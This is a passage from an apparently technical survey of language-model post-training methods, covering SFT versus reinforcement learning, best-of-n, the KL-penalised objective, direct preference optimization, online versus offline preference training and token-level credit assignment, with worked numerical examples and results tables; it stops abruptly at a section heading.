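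The variety of SFT examples may matter as much as their number. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) compares models that had the same reinforcement learning after SFT on either diverse or similar examples, and reports that those trained on diverse examples generalize better. A varied set gives reinforcement learning more kinds of answer to select from.

Some developers have skipped SFT. Chen and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example of a model trained by reinforcement learning purely on its own outputs. They tried the same method for medicine, starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, a base model with 8 billion weights, and compared it with two other approaches. The teacher in the table is a stronger model that supplied example answers.

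| Training | HealthBench (open questions) | Medbullets (multiple choice) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 30.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59.8 | 48.1 |
| SFT on the teacher's answers, then reinforcement learning | 64.5 | 63.5 |
| OnePO | 67.2 | 65.2 |

Reinforcement learning alone produced most of the gain on open questions but only about half of it on multiple choice. One reason may be that a model can't be rewarded for a fact it never states. To illustrate this, Chen and colleagues invented a medicine and put its name only in the teacher's answers. The model with reinforcement learning alone never learned the name. The model with SFT repeated it but did not recognise that the medicine was fictitious, although recognising this would have earned a higher reward.

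OnePO, Chen and colleagues' own method, has no separate SFT phase but still uses the teacher's answers. For each prompt, it adds one teacher answer to the model's own answers if the teacher's scores higher than all of them. Where the model assigns the teacher's tokens very low probability, OnePO boosts their gradient to about the strength it would have in SFT. It drops the teacher's answer once the model can match it. In a test with a different teacher from the one in the table, keeping the teacher's answers throughout lowered the HealthBench score from 65.4 to 52.7, which is worse than reinforcement learning alone.

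OnePO therefore removes SFT as a separate phase but keeps imitation as long as the model has something to learn from it. On IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, reinforcement learning alone scored 37.7, SFT followed by reinforcement learning 48.8, OnePO 54.2 and SFT alone 55.3. Leaving out the demonstrations made the model considerably worse at following instructions, which matters for an assistant meant to do what people ask. Adding reinforcement learning after SFT also lowered the score.

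## Training on preferences without reinforcement learning (2023 to 2026)

LIMA cast doubt on the whole third phase, but a developer can also drop only the reinforcement learning and still train on people's preferences between whole answers. If a simpler method could train a model as well as PPO from the same comparisons, reinforcement learning would be unnecessary, but the preferences would still be useful.

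### Choosing the best of n answers

Best-of-n uses no reinforcement learning. It draws n answers to a prompt from the SFT model, and the reward model picks the best. Suppose the SFT model gives one of two answers, the better one with probability 0.2. All n draws miss the better answer with probability 0.8ⁿ, so if the reward model ranks the two correctly, the user gets the better answer 59 per cent of the time with 4 draws and 97 per cent with 16. An answer with a probability of 0.001 needs about 700 draws for an even chance of appearing.

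To avoid drawing so many answers for every prompt, a developer can fine-tune the model on the winning answers with the ordinary next-token loss, as OpenAI did with top-rated answers for text-davinci-002. With two draws per prompt, the better answer wins 36 per cent of the time, so a model that imitated the winners perfectly would give it with probability 0.36. More training on the same winners would not raise that probability. But if the new model produces two new answers and the reward model chooses again, the probability rises to 0.59, and two more rounds raise it to 0.83 and then 0.97. Each round is plain supervised fine-tuning, but the improvement comes from the new answers, which a person or a model has to judge.

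### What the KL-penalised objective asks for

Without InstructGPT's pretraining term, PPO's objective for one prompt is

Σ_y p(y | x) [ r(x, y) − β log( p(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ) ]

PPO approaches the maximum by trial and error, but the policy at the maximum has an exact formula:

p\*(y | x) = p_SFT(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of p_SFT(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best one, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward:

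r(x, y) = β log( p\*(y | x) / p_SFT(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Putting this into the objective cancels p_SFT and leaves

β log Z(x) − β Σ_y p(y | x) log( p(y | x) / p\*(y | x) )

The first term does not depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between p and p\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The objective is therefore highest when p = p\*.

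For the two answers above, with rewards of 0 and 1 and β = 0.5, the exponentials are 1 and 7.39. Multiplying them by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.80 and 1.48. Dividing each by their sum, Z = 2.28, gives the optimal probabilities, 0.35 and 0.65.

| Policy | Probability of the better answer | Average reward | KL penalty | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Optimum | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
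| Always the better answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

At this β, a policy that always gave the better answer would do no better than the SFT model. At InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a one-point advantage in reward would multiply the odds of the better answer by e⁵⁰, so the optimal policy would almost never give the worse one.

Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use the formula to argue that the problem is better understood as Bayesian inference than as reinforcement learning. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence to give an updated probability. Here the SFT model supplies the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. They argue that the objective is flawed without the penalty because it makes the model collapse onto a narrow set of answers. Adding the penalty gives training a definite target distribution,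 and reinforcement learning is one of several ways to approximate it.

### Direct preference optimization

Nobody can compute the target directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around this. They started from the formula for the reward and noted that the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. For answers A and B to the same prompt,

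r_A − r_B = β log( p\*(A) / p_SFT(A) ) − β log( p\*(B) / p_SFT(B) )

The term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt but not the answer, so it is the same for A and B and cancels in the subtraction. In the example, the log-ratio terms are 0.59 for the better answer and −0.41 for the worse one. Both are 0.41 below the true rewards of 1 and 0, so their difference is still exactly 1.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this difference into the loss that normally trains a reward model. With p for the policy in training,

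loss = −log σ( β log( p(preferred) / p_SFT(preferred) ) − β log( p(other) / p_SFT(other) ) )

The policy's probabilities serve as the scores, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model". If 73 out of 100 labelers prefer the better answer in the example, the loss is lowest when the difference between the two answers' scores is 1. The policy then gives the answers probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, so DPO reaches the same optimum using only the comparisons.

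The gradient of the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward model training, the update is larger when the current scores favour the rejected answer. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without this weighting can cause the model to degenerate. Liu and colleagues class DPO as a one-stage method because it never trains a separate reward model. It also has no value function, so it needs two networks where PPO needs four, and it generates no answers during training.

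Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion weights. On the Reddit summarisation task, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the users' own about 61 per cent of the time, and PPO's 57 per cent of the time. When the same models summarised news articles without further training, the figures were 36 and 26 per cent. People who compared the two models' Reddit summaries directly chose DPO's 58 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve on the SFT model, so the rejected answers apparently mattered. For dialogue, the researchers could not get a public PPO-trained model to beat its untrained base. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO, and DPO performed about as well as best-of-128 or better.

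The PPO model for summaries also seems to have been a fairly weak baseline. People preferred the SFT model's summaries to PPO's 43 per cent of the time, so PPO had improved little on the model it started from.

### Answers that nobody compared

Rafailov and colleagues derived their loss from the optimal policy, but a policy can minimise the loss without being optimal. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers and one comparison, in which a labeler prefers A to B.

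| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. It reaches its minimum when B's probability is 0, regardless of how the policy divides the rest between A and C. PPO cannot move probability to C, because its optimal policy multiplies each answer's SFT probability by the exponential of its reward, and C's SFT probability is 0. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that every policy PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO can also find policies that PPO cannot. The example is exaggerated, since real language models never give an answer a probability of exactly 0, but the DPO loss still doesn't directly restrain answers outside the dataset.

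In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible answers, the reward model and DPO both overrated answers that the comparisons did not cover. DPO raised the probability of some of these answers from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept their probability low because it computes the KL penalty on all the answers the policy produces, including those that nobody has compared.

Xu and colleagues report that PPO beat DPO in all their experiments on dialogue and programming, with models of up to 34 billion weights. They attribute PPO's poor results in academic comparisons partly to its settings, and recommend large batches, normalised advantages and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. This is a fair objection to earlier results favouring DPO. But PPO and ordinary DPO differ in both the algorithm and the source of the answers, so comparing them does not show which difference matters.

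### Fresh answers and stored answers

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared offline and on-policy training with the same loss, changing only the answers the policy learned from. The loss was IPO, a relative of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between the two log-ratios instead of an ever wider one. In offline training, the policy learned from a fixed dataset of compared answers. In on-policy training, the current policy produced pairs of answers, and a preference model trained on that dataset chose the better answer in each pair.

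Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a model with 11 billion weights, instead of human labelers, to label the comparisons and judge the results. Most policies had 770 million weights. On four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations, on-policy training generally did better at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. Its best result was also higher on every dataset, by a wide margin on summaries and helpfulness and a narrower one on the other two. The researchers then tested five explanations for the gap.

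| Possible reason for the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy training covers more varied answers | Save all the answers from an on-policy run, shuffle them and train on them offline | Little improvement, except on chatbot conversations |
| The stored answers are too poor | Train offline on answers from the finished on-policy model | Only slightly better than the SFT model |
| The offline policy is bad at telling winners from losers | Compare this skill with the quality of its own answers | Almost no relation |
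| The loss works by contrasting two answers | Imitate only the winner of each pair | Gap remains, except on chatbot conversations |
| The models are too small | Increase the policy to 11 billion weights | Gap narrows slowly |

The first test is the most informative. Training on the saved answers in their original order reproduces the on-policy run exactly, because the program makes the same updates in the same sequence. Shuffling the answers slightly did no harm, but shuffling them thoroughly removed most of the benefit. The policy benefited from receiving comparisons between answers like those it was giving at the time.

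In the third test, offline policies learned to pick the preferred answer in 60 to 70 per cent of stored pairs, while on-policy ones stayed below 50 per cent but wrote better answers. Offline training also made the preferred answers less probable. Suppose the SFT model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.010, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.005 and the other to 0.001. With β = 0.5, the DPO loss improves from 0.69 to 0.37 even though the preferred answer has become less likely. The combined probability of 0.014 that the two answers lost has gone to answers outside the pair, as in Xu and colleagues' example.

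Tang and colleagues tried several ways of building the fixed dataset of answer pairs. Training worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the SFT model, where training starts. A wider quality gap between the two answers did not help by itself.

### Why a reward model should add nothing

These results are harder to explain than they look. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the answers in on-policy training contain no new human judgements. The reward model labels those answers, and it learned from the same human comparisons that DPO uses. The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that passing those comparisons through a reward model can lose information about people's preferences but cannot add any.

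Swamy and colleagues prove that under ideal conditions DPO and RLHF end with the same policy. The argument has three steps:

1. Training the reward model finds the scoring function that best fits the comparisons.
2. DPO fits the same comparisons with the same loss, but writes each score as a log-ratio of the policy's probabilities. If the two networks can represent the same scoring functions, both methods find the same one.
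3. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy whose log-ratios match those scores. DPO has already found it.

The result holds for any number of comparisons, however little they cover. It assumes that training finds the exact optimum and, in the simple form of the proof, that only one function fits best. Xu and colleagues' example has no unique best fit, so both theorems can be true.

A second proof covers training a model to prefer a written demonstration to its own answer, as some developers do. With the simplest loss for this, the average update is identical to that of SFT, so generating the model's own answers without judging them adds nothing on average. This is because the average of ∇log p over those answers is zero, which is also why subtracting a baseline in reinforcement learning doesn't change the average update.

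### The controlled experiment

In practice the two methods gave different results. Swamy and colleagues compared them on the Reddit summarisation task, with about 93,000 comparisons, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights. The reward model started from the same SFT model as the policy, had one extra layer and trained on the same comparisons. To rule out the algorithm as a cause, they used DPO for both offline and online training. In the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and worst as a pair. The settings and number of updates were the same for both.

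GPT-4o judged the summaries and preferred those of the online version more often. The online version's win rate stayed 10 to 12 points above that of offline DPO when the researchers varied the amount of data. The online procedure also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO, without any further human judgements. A second pass of offline DPO did not close the gap. The online version also did better on the mathematical objective that both methods are supposed to optimise, so its advantage did not depend on GPT-4o's judgements. The offline baseline was strong, because the researchers had tuned it until it scored well above earlier published results for DPO.

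They then went through the available explanations.

Tang and colleagues conclude, roughly, that fresh answers are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how fresh answers help, since the reward model supplies all the labels. In principle, a program could compute the optimal policy from the reward model without sampling any answers.

Offline training moves the model further from the SFT model. Both versions used the same form of constraint here, and other researchers had added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without fully closing the gap.

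Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate. This is evidence against the hypothesis that extra answers make the optimisation easier, just as filling in more squares makes a Sudoku easier to finish even when the original numbers already determine the solution. If redundant answers helped in this way, more of them should have helped more.

**Reward models make better use of varied data.** The researchers replaced the human comparisons with a narrow set, in which the SFT model had written every summary and GPT-4o had chosen the winners. The online procedure still improved the model already trained with offline DPO, but when it started from the SFT model, it did only about as well as offline DPO. This fits Tang and colleagues' finding that stored answers work better when they come from the model about to be trained, so the source of the answers probably explains part of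 the gap.

**Reward models generalise better to new answers.** The evidence supported this explanation. On held-out comparisons, a reward model that scored the whole summary was more accurate than one that added up a score for each token, and DPO's implied scores were the least accurate. The same order appeared when the researchers used each model for best-of-n, and the differences became clearer as n grew. But all the models had been trained on the same data from the same starting point, so the finding itself still needed explaining.

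### Judging and writing

Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In many problems, a solution is easier to check than to find, a difference they call the generation-verification gap. In their example of a maze, checking a path only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right direction at every square.

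A reward model has the simpler task because it only has to learn a rule for recognising good summaries, which it can do from a limited number of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then works out how to write summaries that satisfy the rule, whereas DPO has to learn how to write directly from the comparisons. Using a reward model therefore narrows the search to policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons but are best only under a complicated rule. Swamy and colleagues prove that, again under ideal conditions, DPO would find the same policy as RLHF if it could search only the narrower set. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction other than training a reward model first.

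The explanation also assumes that training tends to find a simple function when one fits. Otherwise the reward model would have no advantage, because the two networks are the same size and could represent equally complicated functions. Much research on neural networks suggests that the assumption is right, though researchers disagree about why.

Three experiments tested the proposal. In the first, a reward model much smaller than the policy chose among the policy's summaries about as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. This would be expected if the rule is simple. OpenAI's choice of a 6-billion-weight reward model for the 175-billion-weight InstructGPT is also consistent with a simple rule.

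The second experiment made writing easier by having the models summarise each post in two words, which leaves little to plan. Here, online training improved on offline DPO by about one point at most.

The third experiment made judging harder. The researchers replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a score for how many words of a reference summary appear in the output in the same order. To judge by this score, a model would have to know the reference summary for each post, and a model that knew it could write it down. Online training brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO still raised the score slightly, so the models had room to improve.

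The predictions held, but each result has another possible explanation. A two-word summary also gives the model almost no chance to make a mistake and then build on it. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the reference summaries for new posts, so it may have learned an inaccurate score, and training on an inaccurate score would not help under any theory. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others. Their theory also predicts that the gap should vanish with enough comparisons, but it stayed about the same at every dataset size they tried. They attribute this to the dataset being far too small to specify how to write a good summary.

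### Which part of RLHF the evidence supports

Swamy and colleagues studied one task, summarization, using models of at most 6.9 billion weights, and GPT-4o was the judge in most tests. Their online version also differs from InstructGPT's procedure because the policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before the update and training used no policy gradient.

| Method | Separate reward model | Source of the answers | Training |
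|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Yes | SFT model, at the time of use | None |
| DPO | No | Fixed dataset | Loss on pairs |
| Online DPO in Swamy and colleagues | Yes | The model itself, in one batch | Loss on pairs |
| PPO | Yes | The current policy, in every round | Policy gradient |

Experiments by Tang and colleagues and by Swamy and colleagues favour the third row over the second. They are evidence that a separate judge and fresh answers help, but they don't show whether the policy gradient, the value function and the clip add anything more. Xu and colleagues' results favour PPO over DPO, but don't isolate the effects of those components. Whether online DPO counts as reinforcement learning depends partly on the definition. It does under Goldberg's broad definition, because the model learns from outside scores of its own answers.

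The case for training on preferences is firmer. In the September 2026 edition of his book on RLHF, Lambert recalls that many papers after ChatGPT offered limited instruction tuning as an approximate substitute for RLHF. He concludes that "RLHF and related methods" have repeatedly proved hard to do without. This is an experienced practitioner's reading of the literature, not a new experiment. Because the related methods include DPO, it supports training on preferences more than it supports PPO.

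Tang and colleagues also deny that offline methods must do worse. A developer can train with DPO, have the new model answer the prompts again, collect judgements of those answers and repeat. Each round uses a fixed dataset, but its answers come from the latest model. If the rounds are frequent enough, the procedure becomes on-policy training.

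## How one judgement is divided among many tokens (2020 to 2026)

In RLHF, people judge whole answers, but training changes the probabilities of single tokens. In a 2020 online discussion of the summarisation paper by Stiennon and colleagues, one critic asked why anyone should use this indirect method. Someone improving a model for non-fiction who reads "Paris, the capital of Canada" wants the token "Canada" to be less probable at that point. That is already a preference about next-token probabilities, which are what a language model computes. RLHF turns it into a preference between whole texts and then relies on training to recover the preference about the token.

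### The objection from a single wrong token

The critic proposed that annotators mark tokens as good or bad, and that training simply raise the probability of the good ones and lower that of the bad ones. Another commenter replied that this was the existing method with a shorter horizon, and that the only change needed was to assign credit over one token instead of a whole text. The critic answered that the timing of the rewards would also have to change. If the score still came only at the end and the program assigned credit over just one token, all the credit or blame would go to the last token and the rest of the model's behaviour would stay the same. The other commenter agreed. The replies dealt with the mechanics and did not address the proposal's premise that people can often identify the faulty token.

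Some faults can be traced to a particular token. Someone reading from left to right can object at "Canada", knowing only the words before it. But which token is wrong depends on the prompt. If the user asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the token to change is "Canada", but if the user asked for the capital of Canada, it is "Paris". Drifting off topic is harder to place because, as in the cactus example, the words that begin the drift can also begin a good sentence. An omission has no token to mark, since an answer about a medicine can leave out a dangerous interaction even though every word in it is unobjectionable.

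Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark errors in paragraph-length answers to factual questions. Two annotators seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false or unverifiable claim, and on whether a sub-sentence (a stretch between commas or semicolons) was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. The researchers had annotators judge missing information only for the answer as a whole.

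A departure from the topic is therefore harder to locate than a wrong fact but easier to locate than an omission. Readers can usually say which clause left the topic, though not which token. This weakens the argument that such judgements have to apply to the whole answer, but it doesn't justify the critic's proposal to label tokens.

Relevance was also difficult to judge because readers may disagree about whether background information is helpful or beside the point. The reward model that Wu and colleagues trained to detect irrelevant sub-sentences was right 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 77.8 per cent for the one that detected factual errors in sentences. They examined 20 of the relevance model's mistakes, and all of them involved background information related to the question.

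### The answer as one action or as many

The policy gradient can treat a whole answer as a single action, so that one score gives every token the same weight. It can also treat each token as a separate action, so that the weights can differ between tokens. PPO calculates these per-token weights with its value function.

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for treating the whole answer as a single action. The reward model scores only finished answers, and nothing unpredictable happens between tokens, since each new token is just added to the text. The researchers also think noise is less of a problem than in robotics, because a model that has been through pretraining and SFT puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. PPO's value function reduces noise, but its mistaken predictions can push training in the wrong direction.

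Their preferred method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), needs no value function. The model produces several answers to a prompt, and the baseline for each is the average score of the others. If four answers score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the first answer has a baseline of 0.33, and each of its tokens gets a weight of 3 − 0.33 = 2.67.

They compared methods on the Reddit summaries and on a public set of conversations, using base models from the Pythia and Llama families with about 7 billion weights. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the ones in the dataset.

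| Method | Action | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, conversations (Pythia) | Win rate, conversations (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | Whole answer | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE, average past reward as baseline | Whole answer | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Policy gradient with a value function | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

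The second and third rows compare the two views most closely, and they differ by at most 3 points. Giving each token its own weight brought no benefit here and required a second network. PPO's low scores are weaker evidence. Its answers in the Llama test averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 47.2 for REINFORCE, so that run probably had a problem that better settings could have prevented. Xu and colleagues, who tuned PPO carefully, got much better results with it.

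Ahmadian and colleagues also tested parts of PPO separately. The reward was highest when λ was 1, where the advantage doesn't depend on the value function's later predictions, and fell steadily as they lowered λ to 0. The clip took effect less than 5 per cent of the time, and removing it did no harm. This fits the small role that the clip probably played in InstructGPT.

When λ is 1, the two views lead to the same update on average, because a baseline can depend on the text so far without changing the average, but they differ in how noisy each update is. The experiments therefore indicate that a value function may not be worth training, but they do not show whether some tokens deserve more of the credit than others.

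### A twelve-token answer

Suppose a user asks how often to water a cactus in winter, and the model replies, "Water it monthly in winter. Many people travel then." If each word, each full stop and the end marker count as one token, the answer has twelve tokens. The reward model scores the whole answer 0.3. A second, which scores segments, gives the first sentence 0.9 and the second −0.6, and the program divides each score equally among the segment's six tokens. The numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the KL penalty.

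| Token | Reward, final only | Reward, by segment | Still to come, final only | Still to come, by segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| it | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| monthly | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| in | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| winter | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| . | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | −0.45 |
| Many | 0 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.60 |
| people | 0 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.50 |
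| travel | 0 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| then | 0 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| . | 0 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| End marker | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

The last two columns add up the rewards from each token to the end of the answer. Without a baseline, the policy gradient weights each token by this sum. With the final-only reward, the update makes every token more likely, including those in the sentence about travel. With the segment reward, it makes that sentence less likely, and "Many", where the drift begins, gets the largest decrease. It also makes "winter" less likely, even though that token comes before the bad sentence, because its sum includes that sentence's reward. This evens out over many samples, since other answers with the same first sentence continue with something useful.

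An accurate value function would remove the difference between the two schemes. Suppose answers that begin with this first sentence score 1.2 on average. With a final-only reward, the value function predicts 1.2 just before "Many", the answer earns 0.3, and the advantage with λ = 1 is −0.9. With the segment reward, the first sentence has already earned 0.9, so the value function predicts 0.3 for the rest. The rest earns −0.6, and the advantage is again −0.9. Spreading out a fixed total reward can therefore help only while the value function predicts badly, as it does early in training. A method can help more if it adds new information about where the faults are.

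### Labels on spans

The span labels of Wu and colleagues do add new information. The researchers trained one reward model for each kind of error. The first gives every sub-sentence +1 or −1 for relevance, the second does the same to every sentence for factual accuracy, and the third gives the whole answer a score for completeness. The researchers multiplied each reward by a weight they chose, and PPO receives the result at the last token of the text it applies to. For comparison, the same annotators also chose between whole answers, and the researchers used those choices for standard RLHF.

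| Training | Sub-sentences without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| SFT, then RLHF on whole-answer preferences | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| SFT, then RLHF on span labels | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

These figures come from the reward models used to train the system in the last row, which gives it an advantage. But annotators who checked answers to 200 questions found similar differences. When they compared the overall quality of the two RLHF systems, they preferred the one trained on span labels for 30.5 per cent of questions and the other for 24.5 per cent, and rated the rest as ties. The gain is modest, but the other system had been trained on this kind of preference.

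Relevance, the quality closest to staying on topic, improved least. Training on whole-answer preferences reduced it below its level after SFT, and training on span labels only prevented that decline. Raising the weight on the relevance reward from 0.3 to 0.4 increased the share of relevant sub-sentences to 63.7 per cent, but made the answers shorter, less accurate and much less complete. Without any reward for relevance, the model copied long stretches of its source passages, and its average answer length grew from about 102 to 179. Span labels show where the faults are, but someone still has to decide how much each kind of fault matters, which the labeler does in every whole-answer comparison.

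Marking the errors in one answer took annotators about six minutes per question, about the same as comparing four answers. Writing an answer from scratch took about fifteen minutes. Wu and colleagues also report that annotators agreed more often on particular errors than on which answer was better overall.

### Redistributing the reward model's score

Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *R3HF*, tried to find the important tokens without any new labels. Their program applies an ordinary reward model to the answer after every token and gives each token the change in score that it causes:

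reward for token t = r(x, y₁ … yₜ) − r(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In the R3HF paper's example, a user asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The answer begins with "Yes" and scores 0.8. Ordinary PPO gives the 0.8 to the end marker, while R3HF gives the largest share to "Yes". The changes in score from token to token add up to the score of the full answer minus the score of the prompt alone, because the intermediate scores cancel. The prompt's score is the same for every answer to it, so subtracting it doesn't change the best policy.

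The table shows GPT-4's verdicts on models built from the 7-billion-weight LLaMA, each compared with the SFT model it started from. The last two rows show different ways of combining a reward for helpfulness with a penalty for harm.

| Task | Wins with ordinary RLHF | Wins with R3HF |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 37.5% | 59.5% |
| Summarising Reddit posts | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| Helpful and harmless answers, fixed weights | 28.5% | 29.5% |
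| Helpful and harmless answers, adjustable weights | 31.0% | 33.5% |

The largest gain is the least certain, because R3HF was compared with a version of ordinary PPO that had achieved almost nothing. That version lost to the SFT model on 38.0 per cent of the questions, slightly more than it won. No people judged the results. Wu and colleagues had seen a similar benefit in a simpler task, where GPT-2 had to continue a text without becoming offensive. Rewarding each sentence for the change it caused in an automatic toxicity score reduced average toxicity from 0.192 to 0.081, while one reward for the whole text reduced it only to 0.130.

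Li and colleagues tried dividing the final score equally among all the tokens in the answer, and the model did worse than with a reward given only at the end. They think the even split made it harder for the policy to tell which tokens mattered.

But a reward model may score unfinished answers unreliably. Rashid, Wu and colleagues prove in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) that a reward model trained only on complete answers can give an unfinished one any score, because its loss doesn't depend on those scores. It could give every unfinished answer 0 and still fit the comparisons perfectly. R3HF would then assign the whole reward to the last token, as ordinary PPO does. Reward models can also be erratic in practice, as Huang and colleagues saw with unfinished summaries.

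Arbitrary scores for unfinished text do less damage in R3HF than this suggests. At any token, the remaining reward is the final score minus the score of the text before that token, so the earlier score serves as a baseline. A bad baseline adds noise but doesn't change the average update.

Rashid and colleagues propose training the reward model on unfinished answers as well. They count the opening of a preferred answer as preferred to an equally long opening of the rejected one, although they concede that people would find such fragments hard to compare. With enough data, the score of an opening reflects how likely it is to become a preferred answer. "Summer is also when" would get a middling score because it could begin either a preferred or a rejected answer. They use this reward model to steer a language model's choice of tokens without changing its weights, and report results similar to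 those of models fine-tuned with PPO or DPO.

### Segment rewards

Tokens may be too small a unit to score, since many are fragments of words. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, score short phrases instead. A new segment starts wherever the SFT model is very uncertain about the next token, on the theory that the words inside a phrase are easier to predict than the start of the next phrase. The reward model scores each segment, and the program averages the scores over the answer. People compare only whole answers, so the Bradley-Terry loss trains the reward model to make these averages match their choices. PPO then splits each segment's reward equally among its tokens, as in the worked example.

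The table shows results for Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights, on two sets of open-ended prompts. Language models judged the answers, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length.

| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| Token | 27.8% | 27.2% |

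Rewards for segments also did best on both tests with a newer version of Phi-3, and on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with an 8-billion-weight Llama model. With those two models, rewards for single tokens also beat rewards for whole answers, so the right unit seems to depend partly on the model. The gain also depends on how the rewards are scaled. PPO needs rewards on a standard scale, and Yin and colleagues adjusted the scale according to the segment's position in the answer. With simpler adjustments, or none, the AlpacaEval result fell to between 17 and 20 per cent, well below the result with an ordinary whole-answer reward.

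They also tried scoring segments with a reward model trained on whole answers. The AlpacaEval result dropped to 14.4 per cent and the answers became very short, which supports Rashid and colleagues' warning about unfinished text.

### The scores inside DPO

DPO has no reward model to redistribute, but its score for an answer splits naturally among the tokens, because log-probabilities add up:

score of y = Σₜ β log( p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / p_SFT(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

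Each term can count as the reward for one token. *Direct Preference Optimization* had treated the answer as a single action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss again with each token as an action, and showed what the terms mean at the optimum:

β log( p\*(yₜ) / p_SFT(yₜ) ) = rₜ + V(after token t) − V(before token t)

The right-hand side has the same form as δ in PPO, which measures how much a token improves the expected reward, except that V is now the best achievable future reward after the KL penalty. If the reward comes only at the end, an earlier token has a positive score when it raises V and a negative score when it lowers V.

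This partly answers the critic of 2020. Suppose a labeler prefers "Paris, the capital of France" to "Paris, the capital of Canada". The tokens up to "of" are identical, so their terms cancel when DPO subtracts one score from the other, and the judgement between the two answers affects only the terms for "France" and "Canada". Most pairs of real answers differ almost everywhere, however, and the comparison determines only the difference between their total scores.

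How training uses the remaining freedom is an empirical question. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any division of reward among tokens, apart from differences that would not affect the best policy, and they report that it performs some kind of credit assignment. *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) cites their evidence for the more cautious claim that a model can pass the signal on to key tokens "to some extent". According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the original DPO leaves the division implicit, and later methods make it explicit. Rafailov and colleagues also found that beam search meaningfully improved a DPO model's output. Beam search looks for probable text, which in a DPO model amounts to looking for text with high token rewards.

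### When the score has to be a sum

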